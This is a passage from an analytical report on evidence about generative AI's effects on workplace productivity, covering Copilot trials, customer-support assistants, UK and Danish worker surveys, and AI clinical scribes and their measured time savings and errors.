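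Microsoft's publicity is more selective. Its *AI Data Drop*, an article for business readers, highlights an insurance company where the number of individual emails read fell by 21%. Across the 56 firms in the companion paper, the fall was about 6% for licence holders and 14% for users. Among dozens of firms, a few will show large changes by chance, so the most impressive result is a poor guide to what the next customer will get. A Copilot trial at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which was not written up by Microsoft, found satisfied staff but no evidence of productivity gains (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*).

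Telemetry contains no text, which is a larger problem than the vendor's interest. Suppose Copilot summarizes a thread of 12 messages for a manager and leaves out that the client has moved the deadline. Her email time falls by five minutes. If her team loses an afternoon because of the omission, that appears in the data as extra time in Word, or not at all. Some of the email time may also have moved to Copilot itself, because a worker who asks its chat window what a client wrote may get the answer without opening an email.

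Copilot has changed a great deal since the trial. In 2023, it mostly summarised, answered questions and wrote drafts on request. Microsoft (2026) describes a version that carries out multi-step actions directly in documents and worksheets. Millions of people at more than a million companies now use it every week, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The trial is therefore better evidence of how people behave when the tool is new than of how they work once everyone in the office has it.

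### More activity among heavy users

A different Microsoft Research study followed people who had started using AI on their own or their employer's initiative. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use* reports that among heavy users (more than 100 uses in 20 weeks), adoption was associated with a 21.2% rise in actions in productivity applications, such as those for documents, and a 7.1% rise in communication actions.

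One hundred uses in 20 weeks is about one per working day. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a "power user" in Microsoft's dashboards averages at least 15 Copilot actions a week and has used it in at least nine of the past 12 weeks. If the two studies count uses in a similar way, many of the heavy users do not use Copilot especially often.

The study used difference-in-differences without randomly assigning who used the AI. The method removes stable differences between people, such as one of them always having written more, but it can't remove the effect of a change that happens at the same time as AI use. For example, two analysts might each perform 100 document actions a week. In March, one of them has to write the annual report. Her actions rise to 140, and because she is writing so much, she also starts using Copilot eight times a week. The other still performs 100 and rarely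 uses Copilot. The method would count the entire 40% difference as an effect of Copilot, even if the report caused all of it.

Selecting heavy users makes this worse. People reached 100 uses partly because they had a lot to write during those 20 weeks, so the group over-represents people whose workload was high or rising. Someone on leave for two months is unlikely to qualify. The bias could go the other way, for example if people turned to AI as their other document work was winding down, but an overestimate seems much more likely.

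The randomised trial offers a rough check. Among its regular users, the upper end of the margin of error for conversations replied to is an increase of about 3%, so a 7% rise in that kind of communication looks unlikely, at least with the Copilot of 2023 and 2024. The estimate for documents completed is much less precise. Its margin of error extends to an increase of about 21%, so the trial could have missed a real effect of that size.

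Even if AI caused the 21% rise in actions, that would not mean output rose by 21%. An action might be an edit, and correcting a bad draft takes many edits. For example, an analyst might make 60 edits to finish a two-page note without AI, but 80 to cut a four-page AI draft down to two pages. Her activity would rise by a third, but she would still produce one note. If the AI draft were perfect, she would make almost no edits, and counting them would make her seem far less productive.

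### Customer support, where someone counts the output

Researchers need work that comes in countable units, such as customer-support chats, to measure whether people produce more with AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. An AI assistant based on GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, read each conversation as it happened, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

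The company gave agents the assistant at different times in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared the change in each agent's results after getting it with the change among agents who didn't have it at the time. Except in a small pilot, the company didn't assign access at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Copilot trial. But it measures the number of customer problems an agent resolves per hour, which is a much better outcome measure than the Copilot trial's.

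That number rose by 15% on average. The increase was 14% in the 2023 draft, which is the figure Dillon and colleagues cite and Acemoglu used in his forecast. Agents finished chats sooner, handled more per hour, and resolved a slightly larger share, while customer satisfaction did not fall noticeably.

Less skilled and less experienced agents became about 30% more productive. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience performed as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations declined a little. This is probably because the assistant was trained on past chats, including those of the company's best agents, and suggested similar answers to newcomers. The veterans already knew those answers, and some may have accepted suggestions worse than what they would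 have written.

This resembles the narrowing gap between weak and strong writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where most people pasted in the model's text. The support agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it.

Resolving 15% more problems per hour means spending about 13% less time on each problem (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15). That is close to the 12% fall in email time among people offered Copilot. But support agents spend most of their shift in chats, while the Copilot participants spent little more than a quarter of their week on email, so a similar percentage saved the Copilot participants a far smaller share of their working time.

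There is good reason to doubt that the support result carries over to email and reports, because thousands of support customers ask nearly the same questions and the company has records of which answers worked. A manager who has to tell a client about a delay has no such archive, and the relevant facts may be in a phone call from that morning. Her situation is closer to that of the veteran agents, who gained the least.

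Feedback is also much faster in support than in report writing. If a suggested fix doesn't work, the customer says so within minutes, and the agent tries something else before the problem counts as resolved. A wrong figure in a quarterly report may go unnoticed for months. In support, the customer does part of the checking that a report writer would have to do, and the measured time includes that checking.

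Finally, support agents work from a queue. When an agent finishes a chat two minutes early, the next customer is already waiting, so the company resolves more problems without having to decide how the saved time is used. An analyst who saves two minutes on an email usually has no such queue to fill the time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a worker survey, found a correlation near zero between the time people saved with AI and changes in their output, because they took most of the gain as leisure on the job.

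## Hours workers say they save, and what Danish payroll records show

Field trials can measure what AI does to email or support chats, but most estimates for the whole working week come from asking workers. The British government did this in late 2024, after giving Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 employees in 12 public organisations for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) found that users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, also ran its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports time savings too, but no robust evidence that they made staff more productive.

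### Two evaluations of the same Copilot trial

The Government Digital Service surveyed users towards the end of the trial and got 7,115 responses. Respondents estimated their average daily saving by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported over half an hour. The average was 26 minutes a day, which is about 6% of a 7.4-hour day, or 2.2 hours a week. In Microsoft's randomised trial, users spent about two fewer hours a week on email alone.

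Only about a third of licence holders answered, and they were keener users than the rest. Just 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, while about a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be only nine minutes a day. If they saved half as much as the respondents, it would be about 18 minutes. A department deciding how many licences to buy needs this average, but the survey leaves it very uncertain.

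At the Department for Business and Trade, about 70% of the 1,000 Copilot licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November. For each use of Copilot, licence holders recorded how many hours the task took and how many it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. The evaluators analysed 300 diaries with 1,424 uses.

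The answers to the last two questions can change a saving into a loss. Suppose an official spends an hour editing a briefing with Copilot and thinks it would have taken three hours by hand. The raw saving is two hours. But if she threw the result away, or edited the briefing only because she had Copilot, the evaluators counted the hour she spent as a loss.

| Task | Diary entries | Hours saved per task, raw | Hours saved per task, adjusted |
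|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 153 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

Across all types of task, these averages imply a raw saving of about 56 minutes per diary-keeper per working day, or about 25 minutes after the adjustments. The adjusted figure is almost the same as the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but partly by coincidence, because the survey made no such adjustments and capped the saving at an hour. The raw diary figure is more than twice the survey figure.

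The savings were also uneven. For every type of task, the typical entry was close to zero, and a minority of large savings pulled up the mean.

The adjustment is strict. An official who used Copilot to summarise a report she would otherwise have skipped may have learned something useful, but the evaluators counted only the time this took her. That is right for measuring time saved, but it would be too harsh a measure of Copilot's value to her.

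### Eleven people with a stopwatch

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
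| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each group had only two or three people, so one slow typist could change any of these times. The results are still a useful check on whether the diaries are plausible. The observed times for summaries support the diaries, but those for emails don't. In the diaries, Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email, which is longer than the observed email took from start to finish. The observed saving was 13 seconds, or about 3%, the same percentage that Freeman and colleagues measured for a short email at Trane Technologies. Some emails in the diaries were surely longer, but people entering time in hours may also have rounded up a saving of a minute or two.

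The Excel result is more worrying because diary-keepers reported that Copilot saved 0.6 hours on data analysis, but the people observed using it were slower and made more errors. The slide took less time with Copilot, but it scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with a perfect 5 without it. A diary-keeper who didn't notice such errors would have recorded a time saving.

Part of the reported saving may also come from less checking. In 51% of the diary entries about writing emails and 48% of those about meeting summaries, people said they spent less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. This is a real gain if the output needs less checking, but if people just trust it more, someone else may have to deal with the mistakes. Over the whole pilot, 22% of diary-keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% had not.

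The two British reports disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Government Digital Service reported users' own accounts of their time and productivity, and acknowledged that it could not identify how they spent the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade looked for evidence of productivity beyond users' own reports, but this was not a key aim and it collected little data. It had no measurements from before the pilot, and the non-users who had seen no improvement in their colleagues' productivity were a group of six. The department therefore found no evidence of a productivity gain, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. In interviews, some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others said they went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

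### American workers since 2024

The longest series on time savings comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures count people who didn't use AI for work in the previous week as saving no time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the starting point as 1.6%, but in the current data that is the value for the first quarter of 2025.

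Most of this growth comes from more people using AI. The share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39% in mid-2026. Dividing the hours saved by these shares gives a saving of about 5% of a user's hours at the start and 5.5% at the end. The share of work hours assisted by AI also grew, from 4.1% to 6.3%, so the saving per assisted hour was about 20 minutes at both dates.

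Surprisingly, this figure barely moved while the models improved so much. People who started later may have had work less suited to the tools, or less skill with them, and so lowered the average while earlier users gained more. Managers' savings did rise, from 2.5% of their hours in late 2024 to 3.5% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That average includes managers who don't use AI, so the increase may also reflect wider use.

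The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* describes a March 2026 survey with nearly the same question. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said their work took longer. The average time saved depends heavily on how much the top group saved, which the survey did not measure. The average is about 1.8 hours if people in that group saved five hours each, and 2.3 hours if they saved eight.

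*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in the summer of 2026. Of the workers, 55% did not use AI regularly for work, while 33% used it at least monthly and said they saved an hour or more a week. Only 9% said they saved eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

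Those 9% alone would account for an average saving of at least 0.72 hours per worker across the whole workforce, or 1.8% of a 40-hour week, which is most of the 2.2% that Bick and colleagues report for everyone. If the answers are accurate, the average is a poor guide to a typical office, because most workers save nothing and a few save a full working day. But the respondents came from online panels that do not sample at random, and a few careless answers at the top of the scale can add many hours. If two of the nine percentage points came from people who carelessly ticked the highest option, more than a fifth of the top group would be spurious.

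In a 2025 survey of more than 80,000 people in eight countries by the jobs site Indeed, over eight in ten workers who used AI said it saved them at least an hour a day, HR Dive reports. In the St. Louis Fed's results for November 2024, only about one in five weekly users said it saved them four hours or more in a week. The surveys differ in country and date, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. More likely, "an hour a day" is an easy answer when people aren't asked to think about a particular week.

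### "How many additional hours"

The Real-Time Population Survey asks users how much longer "the same amount of work" would have taken them last week without generative AI. This question is better than asking whether AI makes people productive, because it specifies one recent week and a fixed amount of work.

The phrase "the same amount of work" can inflate the answer. Suppose a policy officer uses AI to summarise five reports in an hour. Without it, she would have spent two hours reading only the two most important ones. Summarising all five by hand would have taken five hours, so she correctly answers that she would have needed four more. But AI saved her only one of the two hours she would actually have spent. In the British diaries, removing such extra tasks reduced the average saving for editing documents from 1.6 hours to 0.4, which suggests that the effect can be large.

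Several other things push the answers up. People may forget the failed prompts that came before a usable draft. Someone who has used AI for two years may no longer know how fast she is without it. The answer options in the Real-Time Population Survey start at less than one additional hour, so users who lost time can't report it, and the Census Bureau's results suggest that such users exist. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, based on a survey of 1,106 employed Americans. AI didn't necessarily slow these people down, because they may have chosen to do the task more often or more thoroughly.

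The answers could also be too low. The highest option in the Real-Time Population Survey is more than four hours, so someone who saved 12 hours is recorded the same way as someone who saved five. If Lazer and colleagues are right about the 9% and a survey counted each of them as saving five hours, it would undercount the time saved by at least 0.27 hours per worker, or 0.7% of a 40-hour week. Workers may not notice AI that is built into their usual software. And if AI makes a report better but no faster to write, the correct answer is zero hours, so the survey leaves out that benefit.

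It isn't clear which errors are larger. For office text, overestimates seem more likely, because much of the text AI adds is text nobody would have written by hand. The cap on the highest answer matters most for the few people who report very large savings.

### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

If AI saves workers a lot of time, the savings might eventually show up in their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers to the government's monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including office clerks, accountants, lawyers, journalists, marketing and human resources staff, customer support specialists, teachers and software developers. The main survey, in late 2024, got about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces.

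About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided training and a company chatbot, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) report that the average saving was far lower, at 2.8% of users' work hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

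| Survey | When | Average saving for users | Average for all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Late 2024 | About 6% | Not surveyed |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Late 2024 | 2.8% | Not reported |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (South Korea) | Mid-2025 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Bick and colleagues (United States) | Second quarter of 2026 | About 5.5% | 2.2% |

The Danish average is probably lower in part because it includes occasional chatbot users, while the Korean and American figures cover people who had used AI in the past week.

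Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on pay using difference-in-differences, comparing pay before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared users with non-users in the same occupation whose employers did not encourage chatbots, and adjusted for age, gender and experience. At the end of 2024, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than this group, and other users earned about 4% more. The same gaps existed before ChatGPT's release, so the 2024 gaps are not evidence that chatbots raised pay. People who already earned more were more likely to start using chatbots, and their pay advantage did not grow afterwards.

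The estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours are close to zero, and the margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The 2025 version, which used records up to June 2024, ruled out effects above 1%. The newer version adds six months of records but has a wider margin of error, so it is the more cautious one to cite.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found no detectable change in pay among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a statistically significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

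They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, and found that total hours at the first group changed by no more than 2% relative to the second. The share of early-career workers fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Encouragement could explain at most about 0.14 of the roughly 0.6 percentage point decline.

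This comparison would miss an effect that reached users and non-users equally. If every firm hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to replace them, the comparison would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects on pay are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. That argument is more convincing for pay than for hiring, because people can judge their own pay rise better than they can judge why a firm didn't hire someone else.

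By December 2024, however, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This gap doesn't measure the effect of chatbots, because many people change occupations for higher pay and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation.

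### Where the saved time may go

The simplest explanation for the lack of effect on average pay is that the time savings were small. If employers had passed on the full value of a 2.8% time saving, pay would have risen by about 2.9%, which the Danish results rule out. A rise of half that size would be within the margin of error. In their 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that employers passed on only 3–7% of users' productivity gains as higher pay. For someone earning 40,000 kroner a month, that is an extra 34 to 78 kroner a month. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved, so if they overstated their savings, employers passed on a larger share of the real gain.

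Some workers reported saving more than an hour a day, which is over 13% of a 7.4-hour day, so small savings can't explain the lack of a visible effect on their earnings. Some of them probably overestimated, but even half that saving should have had a visible effect on their pay if employers shared much of the gain. They must have used the time in ways that don't affect earnings.

Some of the saved time may go to new work. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they spent saved time on other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. About 8% of users whose employers had taken no initiative on chatbots reported entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with roughly 17% of users whose employers had. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved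 fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. People who reported larger savings were also more likely to have new tasks.

Some of the new tasks AI creates reduce the time it saves. If a lawyer saves an hour on drafting and spends half of it checking AI drafts from colleagues, her firm has gained at most half an hour. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Other new tasks, such as writing a policy or setting up a tool, take time now but may save more later, so a firm's gains could start low and grow. Humlum and Vestergaard see their results as consistent with this pattern, which economists call a productivity J-curve, but two years of records aren't enough to show whether the later gains will come.

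In South Korea, slack is the best-supported explanation. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* surveyed 5,512 workers and asked separately about their total hours at work and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. This probably detects slack better than the Danish question, since few people like to say in a survey that they spend saved time on breaks. The paper uses these answers to argue that leisure on the job explains why output did not rise with the time saved.

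The Korean figures support a weaker version of that claim. Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of users' time at work, which is well under half of a 3.8% saving. The lack of correlation is also hard to interpret, because workers estimated both the time saved and the change in output, and two rough estimates can be uncorrelated even if the real quantities move together. More than a third of users reported that their output had fallen, which seems high for a tool they kept using and suggests some had trouble with the question.

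Employers may also keep the gain. A worker can ask for higher pay only if the employer knows about the extra output, or if another firm would pay for it. Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger effect on pay among software developers and marketers, who negotiate individually, than among teachers, whose pay is set collectively, so fixed pay scales are not the whole reason. They suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because AI makes their job easier or more pleasant. This would be hard to see in payroll records, but it fits the British trial, in which 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

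For the average Danish user, small time savings are probably enough to explain the null result. The survey suggests that heavy users spend the time they save on other tasks, and the Korean results suggest that some of it also goes to slack.

### No effect on pay is not no effect on output

Suppose an office clerk used to answer 100 letters a week and now answers 103, with the same quality, salary and hours. Her output per hour has risen by 3%, but her payroll record hasn't changed. The employer may keep the gain as profit, or customers may get their replies sooner. If she instead answers the same 100 letters and takes longer breaks, her payroll record looks the same, although her output hasn't risen.

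Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell these cases apart. Their data on firms' revenue end in 2022, before employers could have gained anything from ChatGPT, so they studied pay and hours instead. Even newer revenue data would miss some of the output of office work, such as a government department's briefings or a clearer report for a colleague, because it isn't sold.

The results for hours are somewhat more informative about what employers did. Hours at workplaces that encouraged AI use did not fall by more than 2% relative to other workplaces, as they would have if employers had used AI to produce the same amount with many fewer staff. So by the end of 2024, these workplaces had not used AI to make large cuts in labour, whether or not they were producing more.

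Employers may since have started to expect more work in the time saved. In the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of American workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI also said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available. Among workers who said only a few colleagues used it, 25% said the same. Demanding employers may be more likely to push AI, so AI need not explain the whole difference. But where expectations have risen, workers have less room to spend the saved time on breaks, and output is more likely to rise even if pay does not.

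## Clinical notes and replies to patients

A clinic's records can help show whether a doctor gets more done, which payroll records can't do for a salaried writer. Patient-record software logs how long a doctor spends on each note and whether she works on it in the evening, and the appointment system counts the patients she sees. American doctors spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). Errors matter more in clinical notes than in most office text because the next clinician may rely on the note when prescribing.

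### From recording to signed note

An AI scribe is a program that drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit. The doctor asks the patient's permission and starts the recording, often on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, which a language model rearranges into a note with sections such as the patient's history and the treatment plan. The draft appears in the patient's record, where the doctor edits and signs it.

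In theory, writing clinical notes is an ideal task for a language model, because most of the content is already in the conversation with the patient and only needs a new form. The doctor still has to add what nobody said aloud, such as her reasons for ruling out a diagnosis. In simulated visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that an AI scribe reduced the share of the visit spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%. That is a fall of 69%, the same percentage Freeman and colleagues measured for article summaries at Trane Technologies. AI scribes have saved far less time in real clinics.

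### Three randomised trials

The largest of the randomised trials ran at the University of California, Los Angeles, from November 2024 to January 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to use a competing scribe called Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Relative to the control group, time per note fell 9.5% with Nabla and 1.7% with DAX, though the DAX result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

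UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla, an AI scribe, went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds can be credited to the scribe. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save a little under eight minutes daily.

These are intent-to-treat estimates, and physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved no time in the other visits, it saved about 23 ÷ 0.295 = 78 seconds per note written with it. Physicians chose when to use it, presumably for visits where they expected it to help, so the saving per note might be smaller if they used it for every visit.

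Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, studied 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin who started using an AI scribe called Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. Clinicians still waiting to start served as the comparison group. Time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, excluding a few extreme readings. Work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded outliers.

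Differences in use could explain most of the gap between the 20 minutes a day saved in the Wisconsin trial and the eight saved in the UCLA trial. The Wisconsin clinicians used their scribe far more, for a median of 71% of notes. If the UCLA physicians had used Nabla that often and saved the same 78 seconds each time, they would have gained about 18 minutes over 20 notes.

| Trial | Scribe | Clinicians in trial | Share of visits or notes with scribe | Time on notes |
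|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Nabla | 238 | 29.5% | −9.5%, about 23 seconds per note |
| UCLA | DAX Copilot | 238 | 33.5% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Wisconsin | Abridge | 66 | 71% (median) | −20 minutes per eight-hour day |

The UCLA trial is weak evidence that Nabla is better than DAX, because the margins of error overlap widely. The true time saving could be as high as 9.4% for DAX and as low as 1.8% for Nabla. A crossover trial, in which the same people try both products, is better suited to the comparison. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, ran one at Duke University and found that one of two products saved more time and satisfied physicians more, while both reduced burnout. A clinic therefore can't assume that the average result for "AI scribes" applies to the one it buys. The product may also change after the clinic buys it, since vendors update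 these tools without notice, as Afshar and Baumann point out.

Vendors advertise much larger savings than any of these. Microsoft has advertised an average saving of five minutes per encounter for DAX, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The same paper cites a study that compared DAX users with similar colleagues. It found that DAX users saved about 46 seconds per patient, but their after-hours time in the record increased.

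Clinicians' own estimates of the time they save can also be too high. In a pilot of Abridge, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found from software logs that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a bit over an hour in a five-day week. But most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The gap is more striking because the survey included people who used the scribe less.

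### More patients, shorter days or neither

The best evidence on what clinicians did with the time they saved comes from Rotenstein and colleagues, who followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Between 2023 and 2025, 1,809 of them received an AI scribe, mostly because they had asked for one. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time between clinicians with and without scribes. Because the scribes weren't randomly assigned, the study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but its sample is far larger.

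For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a 10% reduction. Their total time in the record fell by only 13.4 minutes, and the time they spent in it outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the saved time went to other work in the record, such as answering patients' messages or checking test results.

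For every eight scheduled hours, the clinicians in this study spent about another three and a half in the record outside scheduled time, so those 16 minutes are a bit over 2% of the combined hours. American workers report saving close to the same share of all working hours with AI, although the two figures come from very different methods.

Adopters also delivered 0.49 (1.7%) more visits a week than they otherwise would have. In the raw averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so adopting the scribe seems to have been associated with a smaller decline. At Medicare's rates, the additional billing came to $167 per clinician a month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe.

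Suppose a doctor has 24 scheduled hours a week and an extra visit takes 25 minutes, including the paperwork. She saves 48 minutes on documentation and uses about 12 of them for the extra half visit. A quarter of the saving therefore goes to additional patients, and the rest does not appear in either the visit count or the after-hours log.

Other studies mostly found even smaller effects. At the University of Chicago, Pearlman (2025) found that clinicians spent 1.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment, with no significant change in after-hours documentation, appointment length or the number of appointments. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes, but total time per patient, a little over 13 minutes, did not change significantly. Eye contact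 rose from 70% to 77% of the consultation. A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a larger rise of 0.80 visits a week among adopters, along with changes in how they coded and billed their work.

Higher billing isn't necessarily a gain for patients. If a scribe records a problem that the doctor dealt with but would have forgotten to write down, the clinic gets paid for work it did. But if the scribe only makes a routine visit sound more complicated, the insurer pays more for the same care. Lead author A Jay Holmgren says that what drives the gains remains an important question.

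Wisconsin found a clearer realised gain from using fewer human scribes, rather than from saving doctors time. Before AI, many of its clinicians had remote scribes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with one fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Hospitals that never employed human scribes can't make this saving. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a human scribe programme in two emergency departments that reduced documentation time by 36%, which is a high standard for AI to match.

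### Exhaustion fell more than the minutes did

*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale in a Wisconsin trial. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion dropped from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this did not meet the trial's significance threshold, which was stricter than usual because there were two main outcomes.

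At UCLA, measures of burnout and task load improved about as much with DAX as with Nabla, although DAX saved almost no time. Time savings therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the Rotenstein study, also says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout.

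One plausible explanation is that doctors no longer have to listen, remember and type at once. Editing a draft may also feel easier than starting from an empty page, even if it takes as long. But the clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, many had wanted one, and they rated their own exhaustion, so some of the improvement may reflect their enthusiasm. Studies without a comparison group are especially vulnerable to this bias. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days at six health systems, but it has no control group to show whether burnout would have fallen anyway.

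For an employer, doctors' relief may be worth more than the time they save. If it keeps even a few doctors from quitting, the clinic avoids the cost of replacing them, which measures of time per note don't include. None of these trials was long enough to test whether fewer doctors quit.

### What the draft leaves out

The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These reports probably understate the number of errors, because physicians could report only those they noticed. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because the draft still reads well. If a note leaves out chest pain, the doctor will catch it only by remembering that the patient mentioned it.

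Afshar and Baumann assessed quality more systematically, scoring 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. However, a language model did the scoring, and rare, serious errors barely change an average. If 99 notes score 4.5 and one omits a drug allergy and scores 1, the average is still 4.47.

*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies, only four of them randomised trials. Formal accuracy audits were rare, and those that were done found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. The scribes may well have improved since then, but with so few audits, it would be hard to tell by how much.

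Notes can also get longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study that found both effects. Every clinician who later opens the record has more to read, which offsets some of the time the writer saves.

### Draft replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and since 2023 some have used a language model to draft the replies. The doctor sees the draft below the patient's message and can edit the draft or write a new reply.

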